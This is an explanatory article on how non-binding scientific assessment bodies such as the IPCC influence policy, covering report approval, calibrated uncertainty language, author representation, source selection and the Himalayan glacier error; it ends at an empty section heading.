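# How non-binding scientific panels shape policy: the IPCC, comparable bodies and the new panels on AI

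## What scientific assessment bodies are and what "non-binding" means

A scientific assessment is an expert group's review of existing research on a question that policymakers have asked. Governments began commissioning international assessments in the 1970s for environmental problems that no country could study or solve alone, first acid rain and later the ozone layer, climate change and the loss of species. *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (Bennett, Reid and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 140 since the first, on air pollution, in 1977. Similar bodies report on food safety, the causes of cancer and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. None of these bodies can order a government or a company to do anything, but treaties, laws and court rulings cite their reports. Some reports have changed what governments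 do, while others, written with as much care, have had hardly any detectable effect.

### What an assessment body does

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form that decision-makers can use. "Formal" means an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Public" excludes the confidential advice a minister gets from her own scientists. The definition allows assessments to include new research, though the IPCC, the best-known assessment body, does none.

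The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments, currently 195 by the IPCC's count, although the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would withdraw, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Government delegates meet at least once a year, agree on the budget and the outline of each report by consensus, and approve the summaries line by line. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A full set of reports takes several years, and the current, seventh cycle (AR7) began in July 2023. The IPCC (2024) describes its work as "policy-relevant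 but not policy prescriptive". Its scientists may project the effects of different emissions paths and discuss what a given response would involve, but they do not tell governments which response to choose.

Scientific assessment bodies differ from research institutes, regulators and inspectorates. A research institute produces new findings by running experiments, building models or taking measurements. IPCC authors read what other people have published and judge how far it can be trusted; the IPCC does not conduct research or monitor climate data itself. A regulator makes or applies rules, as a medicines agency does when it refuses to license a drug. An inspectorate sends people to check things in person, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with the nuclear material that states have declared.

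Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, point out that the same findings, word for word, would affect policy differently depending on whether they came from an independent research institute, the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace.

### Two missing powers

Assessment bodies usually lack two powers, and people who call them "toothless" tend to have only one of these in mind.

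A report is non-binding when it creates no legal duty for any government or company to act on its findings. A state that reads an IPCC report and builds coal plants anyway breaks no IPCC rule, though it may break some other rule. Scientific advice can still gain legal force through a treaty, even when the advisers have no legal power themselves. For example, the IPCC publishes methods for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and countries use them to prepare the inventories they submit under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The duty to submit an inventory comes from that treaty.

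The other is the power to demand data or to inspect. A body can have this power and still be unable to compel anything else. Nuclear inspectors, for example, may examine a site but cannot punish the state that owns it. The IPCC has no such power. It assesses the published literature and has to do without anything a government or firm withholds. This matters fairly little for the physics of the climate, because researchers publish their temperature records and other researchers check them. It matters far more in fields such as AI, where private companies hold the best evidence.

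### A ladder of influence

If a report cannot compel, whatever influence it has must run through people who choose to respond to it. "Influence" is a loose word for that, and much of the disagreement about whether panels matter comes from people using it for different things. It helps to split it into rungs:

1. The people who could act on the report notice it.
2. They change their beliefs about the problem or its remedies.
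3. They make a different decision: they sign a treaty, pass a law, move money.
4. The people and firms whose conduct causes the problem behave differently.
5. The problem itself shrinks.

Researchers have used ladders of this sort for decades to study how governments use research. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry and colleagues used an older version, by Knott and Wildavsky, to examine what lets social scientists move from each stage to the next. They compared each stage only with the one just below it and found most of the barriers at the very bottom, between researchers who passed nothing on to users and those who passed on something. That result concerns individual academics and probably does not apply to a UN body with a press office, but the method does apply, because each stage needs its own evidence.

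The reason is that every step up depends on something besides the report. An official may accept a finding but lack the votes to act on it, and a parliament may pass a law that nobody enforces. In a case study in Clark and colleagues' book, Susanne Moser found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawai‘i, though they contributed to slower changes in how both states approached the issue. At the global level, the shortfall comes at a higher step. Bennett and colleagues credit assessments with helping governments set objectives and targets under environmental treaties, which would count as success if targets were the only measure, but observe that those treaties have not led countries to do enough at home to meet the problems.

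It is also hard to separate an assessment's effect from other causes. Clark and colleagues began by defining an assessment as influential if governments adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report. Assessments of acid rain, for example, gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time, but Stacy VanDeveer, another contributor to the book, attributes this largely to the changing political context rather than to any change in the assessments. The top rung is the hardest to establish. Cash and Clark call a direct connection between ideas and action "notoriously difficult to document", because so many other factors and delays intervene. They do offer a case in which every step seems to hold. European assessments supported action under the regional air pollution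 treaty, and damage to lakes and forests from acid rain declined.

Most studies measure only uptake, which is the visible use of a report's findings in a treaty, law, ruling, budget or official decision. Uptake is evidence about the third rung, but it is imperfect. It can overstate influence, because a minister may cite a report to defend a choice she had already made for other reasons, without the report having changed her mind. Clark and colleagues hold that assessments work only through the information in them, and so always by changing somebody's beliefs. That may be true of influence in their sense, but a report can be cited without changing anyone's beliefs.

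Uptake can also understate influence. Cash and Clark note that few farmers read IPCC reports. Farmers hear about the climate from agricultural advisers, seed companies, local universities and local media, which all have their own sources. The information may originally come from the IPCC even if no one who passes it on cites a report.

Beliefs can also change before a report is published. In almost every case they studied, Clark and colleagues found that much of the influence came from the years of meetings, drafts and arguments around the report, which changed what the scientists and officials who took part thought about the problem, and that the printed report was the wrong thing to focus on. One kind of group that can spread ideas in this way is what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and remedies and have access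 to decision-makers. Its members need not hold office, as long as officeholders listen to them.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The most widely used explanation of why some assessments have more influence than others of similar quality comes from the same circle of researchers. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) argue that three judgements by an audience determine whether it will change its thoughts, decisions and behaviour in response to an assessment. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the three at length.

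*Salience* is relevance to a choice the user faces. A farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, so a forecast of total rainfall alone may not help with planting, even if the science is excellent. Even a good report loses its salience if it arrives after the vote.

*Credibility* is whether the user finds the information scientifically sound. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who the authors are, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether the result seems to be based on science or on somebody's interests.

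*Legitimacy* is whether the user thinks the process was fair, including who took part, who chose them, and whether anyone considered the concerns of people like the user. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question how few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world it included.

These are judgements by particular people, and one audience may accept a document that another rejects, so anyone who calls a report "credible" needs to say to whom. Cash and colleagues give the example of the High Plains Aquifer, the groundwater under much of the central United States. State officials may find a state geological survey's study of the aquifer credible because other experts have reviewed it and the survey employs the state's best geologists. A landowner who thinks those geologists do not understand conditions on his land will not find it credible.

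The three judgements can support one another. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer. They asked what a cap on pumping would do and what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists did the modelling and kept their peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser acted as intermediaries, in an arrangement that dates from the 1970s. Cash and colleagues report that all parties came to regard the results as relevant, sound and fair. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers saw a need to limit pumping, but they lacked the information to persuade their constituents. The comparison is only suggestive, since Texas and Nebraska also differ in their water law.

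Improving one of these qualities often weakens another. If decision-makers help frame the questions, the answers become more useful to them but start to look political. If scientists exclude decision-makers to protect their independence, they may spend years on questions that nobody in government is asking. Including more parties can make the process fairer but make the science seem weaker to some readers.

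The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little influence because its scientists worked apart from the people it was meant to inform, the negotiators of the Convention on Biological Diversity. UNEP released it in November 1995 at a meeting of the parties to the treaty. It ran to more than 1,000 pages, and over 1,500 scientists had taken part. The organisers had deliberately kept it independent of the treaty's politics and put it through painstaking peer review, and reviewers were generally positive. But the parties largely ignored it, countries did not use it as a source-book for conservation at home, and some developing countries were openly hostile. One scientist who had worked on it said it "sank like a lead balloon". Cash and Clark blame its independence, because scientists who had so little exchange with users gave much of their attention to matters of no use to any policymaker. They also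 quote a critic who complained that the scientific community had decided by itself that the world needed such a report. That is a complaint about legitimacy, so the effort to secure credibility seems to have made the assessment both less relevant and less legitimate.

The facts Cash and Clark report also support another reading, that a more relevant report might have failed too. The parties were deeply divided over whether the treaty should have a scientific assessment at all, and some refused to accept one from outside. By contrast, governments had asked for the IPCC, so its first reports already had an audience.

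A similar doubt applies to the framework as a whole, because it is hard to refute. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a threshold on salience, credibility and legitimacy with several audiences at once, and that falling short on any one of them can make it fail. They also say that the thresholds vary by issue and over time, and they do not claim to know where the thresholds lie. After a report fails, someone can therefore always find an audience that thought it irrelevant, unsound or unfair. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their book as an exploration of propositions that others would have to test. A proper test would record how each audience judged a report before anyone knew whether it had worked.

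## How governments commission and approve an IPCC report

Unlike the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which lost its intended users by keeping them at a distance, the IPCC involves governments from the start. They decide whether to produce a report and what it will cover, leave scientists to write it, comment on the drafts, and approve the summary line by line at the end. The IPCC (2013) procedures, which member governments have amended several times since 1999, set out each stage. The report on mitigation that Working Group III finished in April 2022, as part of the sixth assessment cycle, illustrates the scale of the process.

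### From outline to final draft

A report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau (the experts whom governments elect to lead the IPCC for one cycle) nominate people to attend, and the Bureau members of the relevant working group choose among them. The participants draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agree on its scope, schedule and budget.

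The outline is little more than a list of chapter titles with bullet points, but governments argue over it at length. *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on plenary sessions De Pryck observed between 2014 and 2022, describes attempts to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of it. Authors have a lot of leeway in how they treat each heading, so they can still cover a topic the outline doesn't name. But a topic with its own chapter gets a team of authors who work on it for several years. Before the 2022 mitigation report, Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III, lobbied successfully for a new chapter on demand, covering what people use energy and goods for and how they could live well with less. According to *Inside the IPCC*, an ethnographic study of the sixth cycle, that chapter led to "sufficiency policies" appearing in a Summary for Policymakers for the first time, with a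 definition in a footnote, and some of the authors celebrated.

Governments approved the outline in September 2017, and the IPCC asked for author nominations the same month. Governments can nominate their scientists, but the working group's Bureau members choose the authors and may add experts whom nobody nominated. Under the rules, they should aim for a range of scientific views and regions, gender balance, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. By the IPCC's count, they invited 278 experts from 65 countries in January 2018. Those experts recruited 354 contributing authors to help with particular passages.

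The authors write a first draft from published research, most of it peer-reviewed. The rules require them to describe rival views that each have significant scientific support, along with the arguments. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Each review normally lasts about eight weeks. Every chapter has review editors, usually two to four, who have not written any of it and who make sure the authors deal with the comments. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the expert and government comments, and the authors' replies online.

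The mitigation report assessed more than 18,000 publications and answered more than 59,000 comments, according to the UNFCCC. The physical science report of the same cycle received 23,462 comments on its first draft, 51,387 on its second and 3,158 in a last round for governments, according to the IPCC. The reviewers included 1,891 individual experts but only 47 governments, about a quarter of the IPCC's members. Many governments lack the time, money or expertise to take part, so their delegates may react to the text for the first time at the approval session.

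### Acceptance and approval

Governments *accept* the chapters of an IPCC report, which means that they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed them line by line. The authors stay responsible for the content, and the cover has to state that the report was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail". Governments *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, which means that they must discuss and agree on every line. In 2022 the full mitigation report ran to 3,675 pages and the draft summary to 43. A Technical Summary, which the authors write and governments do not negotiate, sits between the two.

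Approval sessions look like UN negotiations. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors on a podium, and a screen shows the sentence under discussion. If nobody asks for the floor, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence is approved. If a few delegations object, they withdraw with the authors to a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The group may meet for days. If it cannot reach agreement, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the report of the meeting, or the delegates can agree to delete the passage. Because every sentence needs consensus, one determined government can hold up the whole text.

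The 2022 session opened online on 21 March. *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and colleagues, 2022) reports that delegates had approved 3% of the summary a week later, at the halfway point. The other two working groups had approved 22% and 10% by the same stage of their own sessions. The meeting ended on 4 April, two and a half days late, and by then the summary had grown from 43 pages to 63, with 32 extra footnotes. A few countries dominated the discussion, but many others also wanted their own details in the text. *Inside the IPCC* estimates that about forty governments took an active part in the cycle's approval sessions, and one interviewee recalled authors in tears.

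### Calibrated language

Much of the argument in these sessions concerns how sure the authors are, and the IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for that. It uses two scales. *Confidence* is the authors' judgement of how sound a finding is, from very low to very high, and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far the studies agree. *Likelihood* is the probability of a particular outcome, and authors use it only when they can put numbers on the uncertainty. Each likelihood term has a set range:

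| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Because the ranges are wide and overlap, a delegate who privately puts the chance of something at 70% and one who puts it at 95% can both accept "likely". The scale also lets governments change their position over time without admitting an earlier mistake. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and in 2021 governments approved a sentence calling human influence on the climate unequivocal.

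A government that doubts a confidence rating can also ask for a caveat and leave the finding in place. In February 2022 China objected to a section of Working Group II's summary about "overshoot", in which warming passes 1.5°C for some decades and then falls back. The Chinese delegation argued that there were too few data to assess the effects. After four days in a contact group and a tense final plenary, the authors kept their high confidence that some of the damage would be irreversible, and added a footnote explaining why, despite limited evidence on temporary overshoot specifically. China got its caveats in one paragraph but failed to weaken the headline statement, which still warns, with high confidence, of additional severe risks.

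The drawback is that governments can bargain over the confidence rating itself. *Inside the IPCC* describes attempts to lower confidence levels as a regular government tactic. A hurried reader may also take low confidence in a finding to mean that the event is improbable, when it means that the evidence is thin or conflicting.

### What approval is meant to buy

Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. The idea is that a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence elsewhere after its own delegates have accepted it. This seems to be roughly what happens. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie et al., 2025) observes that delegates to the UN climate talks do not usually question the view of climate change in the approved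 summaries. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to approval, because the evidence for human-caused warming grew much stronger while governments were approving these summaries, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without approval.

Approval also binds governments less than the word "ownership" suggests. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States stated in the meeting record that its approval did not endorse all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Hughes explains in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* that they feared their collective approval would look like official endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. Their concern suggests that approval carries some weight, but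 they could still distance themselves from the report without disputing its science.

### The Berlin deletions of 2014

To get this shared ownership, governments give up material that one or more of them will not accept. The best-known case is the approval session for Working Group III's previous report, in Berlin in April 2014. It lasted six days and drew delegates from 107 countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

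The draft summary sorted countries into four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. By one count, upper-middle-income countries accounted for 75% of the worldwide rise between 2000 and 2010. But the result depends heavily on the year used to sort the countries. Marc Fleurbaey, an economist among the report's authors, and two colleagues pointed out that grouping countries by their 2005 income attributes three quarters of the rise to *lower*-middle-income countries instead. The difference arises because China joined the upper-middle group only in 2010. Space Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* reports their view that the first version might lead a reader to think that upper-middle-income countries should accept limits on their emissions, while the second might suggest that lower-middle-income countries need financial support.

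Developing countries did not want either conclusion drawn for them. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* quotes press reports that they feared industrialised countries would use the graphs to reopen the question of who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* quotes a later account of how the argument ended by John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors. Saudi Arabia wanted the income groups removed. Other countries strongly opposed the deletion but could not stop it, since the summary needed everyone's consent. By then it was 4:15 in the morning. The plenary rejected a series of alternative wordings and approved the section with no mention of income groups.

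The deletion affected only the summary. The Center for American Progress compared the approved text with a leaked draft and found that the missing information was still in the 16 chapters. The Technical Summary was also unaffected. This probably explains why the countries that won the deletion were still unhappy. In its record of the session, the IPCC (2014) lists Saudi Arabia and twelve other delegations, including India, Egypt and Malaysia, as having reservations about the income-based groupings in the report. The negotiation can still affect the chapters, because the rules let authors change them after acceptance where this is necessary to make them consistent with the approved summary. The panel noted a list of such changes in Berlin, but material left out of the summary can stay in a chapter without making the two inconsistent.

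The income figures therefore remained public in a report that governments had accepted, but they lost most of their readers and the line-by-line approval that makes a finding awkward to dispute. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, rejected the jibe that the text had become a summary *by* policymakers and insisted that it rested firmly on the science. But in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from his own institute, PIK, he regretted the lack of agreement on how past climate policies had performed. Delegates in Berlin had also fought over a paragraph on the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol. Edenhofer thought the IPCC would become less relevant to policy if it could not get assessments of past policies into its approved summaries.

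The objectors had a point, since Fleurbaey's two calculations show that the choice of grouping is not purely scientific. Printing both might have met the objection, but the deletion left readers of the summary with neither.

A very similar dispute arose in 2022, with the United States now among the objectors. The draft mitigation summary contained a figure comparing actual investment in cutting emissions with the investment needed, and it divided countries into "developed" and "developing". The United States wanted that distinction removed. China, which was classed as developing, wanted it kept and refused a version the authors offered without it. The co-chair dropped the figure, saying it was being lost "because of four words". The figure remains in the Technical Summary, and the IPCC published an edited version a year later in the longer part of its Synthesis Report.

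### Does consensus make the reports too cautious?

Some IPCC authors say that needing a text nearly 200 governments can all accept makes it bland. In interviews for *Inside the IPCC*, one author thought they had softened conclusions under pressure when the evidence was good enough to stand by them, and said "maybe I gave in too much". Another explained that "at 4 am you just say yes". A third found that the negotiated wording had returned to the more nuanced text they had originally written. These authors were exhausted at the time and were recalling the sentences they fought hardest over, so their accounts are weak evidence about the rest of the document.

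A better test is to compare drafts with approved texts. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) did this and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53% across recent assessment reports. Summaries shrank only in exceptional cases, where the subject was politically sensitive and consensus failed, as in Berlin. In the one summary tracked through every revision, most of the changes came before the plenary, while the authors were responding to written comments. Three of the four researchers had helped to run Working Group II, so they had a stake in the process, but anyone can check the lengths.

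A longer summary is not necessarily bolder, since the extra text often consists of qualifications. Some of the 2022 edits made the summary vaguer. Several delegations wanted it to mention emissions without naming their sources, so they pressed to replace "low-carbon" with "low-emissions" and to remove references to phasing out fossil fuels. Templeton and colleagues advised people to read the full report because parts of the summary might need "reverse translation".

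Comparing drafts also misses what the writers leave out because they expect objections. Before the 2022 session, Working Group III's writing team withdrew a figure on the feasibility of different ways to cut emissions. Governments had sent hostile comments about it, the IPCC had no precedent for such a figure in a mitigation summary, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about it. The figure stayed in the Technical Summary. Nobody at the plenary had to object to it, and a study that started from the plenary draft would not detect its removal.

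Defenders of the process usually argue that authors can refuse changes. The rules require the summary to be consistent with the chapters, and De Pryck notes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without its authors' consent. Authors used this power later in 2014, threatening to resign when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from that cycle's Synthesis Report. Broome recalls that this made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and they reached agreement the next day.

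Authors can keep a false sentence out of the summary, but they cannot include a true one if a government will not accept it. Approval is therefore much more likely to produce omissions and vague wording than errors. Readers have good reason to trust what an approved summary states, but less reason to assume that it covers everything important in the chapters. Authors are also less able to block false statements in the social sciences, where it is harder to say exactly when a rewording stops reflecting the evidence.

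Another way to test for caution is to compare old projections with what happened. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten matched later observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers accounted for differences between the emissions and other climate influences the modellers had assumed and those that occurred. The projections showed no systematic tendency to predict too little or too much warming.

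The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because IPCC scientists thought the process was too poorly understood to give a best estimate or an upper limit for it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, use the report as one of their main examples when they argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They trace this caution to scientists' habits of valuing restraint and worrying more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. Removing governments from the approval session would not have fixed the omission, because it was already in the chapters, which governments do not negotiate.

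## Who writes the reports and why people trust or distrust them

The content of the chapters in an IPCC report depends on a few hundred scientists, because governments do not negotiate the chapters. Readers judge the chapters partly by where these scientists come from, whose research they used, who chose them, and how they respond when someone finds a mistake. The IPCC has changed its practices in all four areas since 1990, sometimes only after losing trust.

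### Where the authors come from

In the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, only 10% of authors worked at institutions in the global south (Africa, Latin America, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand). The share had reached 38% by the sixth assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*. For the seventh, Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted 280 such authors out of more than 660, or 42%.

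Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why*, studied who wrote the IPCC's first four assessments, published between 1990 and 2007. More than 75% of authors came from Europe and North America, and 45% of the world's countries, all of them developing, had never supplied one. The researchers then looked for features of a country that might explain its number of authors, including its wealth, its population and whether its people speak English.

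The IPCC tries to correct for this when it chooses chapter teams. Under its rules, each team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more (Standring, *Participant Diversity*, 2022). But the people who choose the teams depend heavily on nominations, which usually come through a government office in each country, often in the environment ministry or the weather service. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC. Its report, *Climate change assessments*, found that scientists in developing countries felt some of these offices did not always nominate the best candidates, either because officials did not know who they were or because politics counted for more than qualifications.

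The country where an author works is also only a rough guide to that author's perspective. Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. But *Whose Views?*, an article from CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, reports that a great many authors who represented Southern countries had trained in Britain or the United States, and argues that they had taken on forms of knowledge that suit Northern interests. Where these authors trained is easy to document, but how it affects what they write is not. They may still bring local knowledge that their colleagues lack, as a Kenyan hydrologist with a London doctorate might when the team writes about Kenyan rivers.

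Frank Biermann argues that the imbalance matters even if the science is right. In "Whose experts?", his chapter in Clark and colleagues' book, he says the scarcity of Southern scientists made developing countries less willing to accept global assessments. Much of his work on the question concerns India. His argument is plausible, because an official in Delhi who cannot check a climate model can call a colleague who helped write the chapter, if there is one. Authors from poorer countries may also raise questions that others would miss. In the early 1990s, for example, Indian critics objected to counting methane from subsistence rice farming in the same way as carbon dioxide from private cars.

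Whether a government accepts a finding also depends on what it might lose by doing so. Developing countries supplied a much larger share of the authors in 2014 than in 1990, but in Berlin some of their governments still refused to accept the income groupings. Biermann's argument is probably better at explaining why governments ignore a panel than why they oppose one.

Recruiting more authors from developing countries does not fill the gaps in the research they assess, because they cannot review studies that were never funded. PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* reports that the IPCC still relies mainly on research from Europe, North America and Oceania, which makes its findings less useful elsewhere.

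Representation can also conflict with expertise. In the fourth assessment, the regional chapters had few lead authors from outside their regions, and five of the seven chapters had at most one contributing author from elsewhere. The InterAcademy Council supported the effort to find local experts but pointed out that some of the leading specialists on a region live outside it, and recommended including them when they had something essential to add.

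### Which research counts

Authors also have to decide which kinds of research to rely on. In the IPCC's third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and adaptation, and 36% of those on mitigation. The rest included government statistics, company reports and papers from the World Bank. Some people told the InterAcademy Council that the IPCC should use only peer-reviewed work. The Council disagreed because that would exclude valuable information, especially about how particular industries and regions are responding to climate change.

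The longest-running complaint about the IPCC's mitigation reports is that they give too much attention to research using integrated assessment models. These computer models link a simplified world economy and energy system to the climate. Researchers use them to calculate, for example, the cheapest combination of energy sources that would keep warming below 2°C. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) tested the complaint by tracing the reports' sources back to 1990.

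The team collected all 33,585 references in the six reports and counted how many came from researchers who work with these models. To identify the researchers, they looked at the most cited people in each report and listed the leading people behind the models that had contributed most to the IPCC. They then went through all 2,108 factual statements in the six Summaries for Policymakers. Since the third assessment, these statements have cited the chapters that support them, so the team could see which chapters the summaries drew on most.

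On average, 10.2% of the references were to the modellers' work, although the field produces only about 1 to 5% of the academic literature on mitigation. The team calculated that the field's share of the references was three to eight times its share of that literature. The summaries relied on the field even more. In the last four assessments, chapters with more than a fifth of their references from this field made up 14.4% of the reports but received 28.8% of the summaries' citations. On average, twelve researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling work that a report cited. Nearly all of these researchers worked in the United States or Western Europe, most were men, and from the second assessment onwards most were also IPCC authors.

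FAU's *Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments*, a summary from Lilliestam's university, gives larger ratios. It says that the reports cite the models at least 10 times as often as their share of the literature would suggest, and that the reports' summaries do so 20 times as often. The first figure seems to come from comparing the 10.2% with the field's share of *all* climate research, which is 0.5 to 1%, and the second from doubling the result. Most climate research has nothing to do with cutting emissions, so three to eight times is the fairer range. The doubling is also doubtful, because the figures for the summaries count citations of whole chapters, while those for the reports count references to individual works.

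Gusheva and colleagues show that the field is prominent, but not that it is *too* prominent, because nobody has established what share it ought to have. Governments ask the IPCC how fast emissions must fall to meet a temperature goal, and these models are among the few tools that give a global answer, so they might deserve more space than a count of publications would give them. The method also overstates the totals somewhat, since it counts everything the modellers wrote, including work that used no model. A statement that cites a chapter full of modelling may rest on another part of it. The team did not measure other fields in the same way, so it could not rule out that one of them is even more prominent.

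It is even harder to say how this prominence affected policy. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that it may have led governments to favour carbon prices and bioenergy with carbon capture (burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground), but they did not test this. They also suggest that delegates may find modelling results easier to approve because a global pathway does not single out any country. That would fit what happened in Berlin, where delegates deleted a comparison of groups of countries.

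The models' share of references has since fallen. They accounted for more than a tenth of the references in over 60% of the chapters of the fifth mitigation report, but in only 20% of the chapters of the sixth. The IPCC may deserve some credit for widening its sources, but Gusheva and colleagues think it more likely that modelling now makes up a smaller share of mitigation research.

Some models influence the IPCC's figures more than others. The sixth mitigation report drew headline figures, such as the year when emissions should reach net zero, from a database of scenarios submitted by modelling teams. The IPCC did not limit how many scenarios could come from one model. In *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO describes a study it carried out and warns that this can bias the statistics. Governments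 may read a median as the field's collective judgement when it partly reflects which teams submitted the most runs.

### The Himalayan glacier error

The worst damage to the IPCC's reputation came from one paragraph in the little-read regional detail of its 2007 report on impacts. The chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence said their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report from WWF, a conservation charity. According to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), the claim was based on news reports, not peer-reviewed studies.

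The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so the InterAcademy Council could later work out how the paragraph had got through review. Six experts reviewed that section of the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors changed nothing and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and referred the authors to studies suggesting that these were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the references and would consider them for the final version. The chapter's review editors did not require them to address either comment.

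The Indian government also objected to the claim in the draft Summary for Policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" and asking the authors to provide a reference or delete it. The authors removed the boxes of regional findings and shortened the text, but the 2035 date stayed in the chapter and in the Technical Summary.

The glacier error became a scandal more than two years later. In late 2009 someone had hacked into the University of East Anglia's computers and released over 1,000 emails between climate scientists, many of whom had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics alleged that the emails showed a conspiracy to manipulate data. Several investigations found no support for this, but reporters and sceptics were already looking for faults when the error came to light. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and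 that its authors had not properly applied the required standards of evidence. They stood by the broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century, reducing water supplies (IPCC, 2010).

In March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, and took evidence from more than 400 people. It examined how the IPCC works but did not assess the climate science. In its report, delivered at the end of August, the Council called the assessment process successful overall but found problems well beyond one paragraph.

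One of these was the Summary for Policymakers on impacts, which reported high confidence in some findings that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to refute easily. For example, a statement that warming may harm some crops somewhere is almost certainly true but is little help to a minister. The Council recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain how they arrived at those probabilities.

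The Council also found that the existing rules on unpublished sources were adequate but that authors did not always follow them. The rules required authors to check the quality of such sources and label them in the reference list, but the Council found few such labels when it searched the 2007 reports. It wanted review editors to use their existing authority, and proposed that they list the most serious comments, which authors would have to answer in detail. This would have helped with the glacier paragraph, since the Asia chapter alone received 1,553 comments on its two drafts.

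### New rules on errors and conflicts of interest

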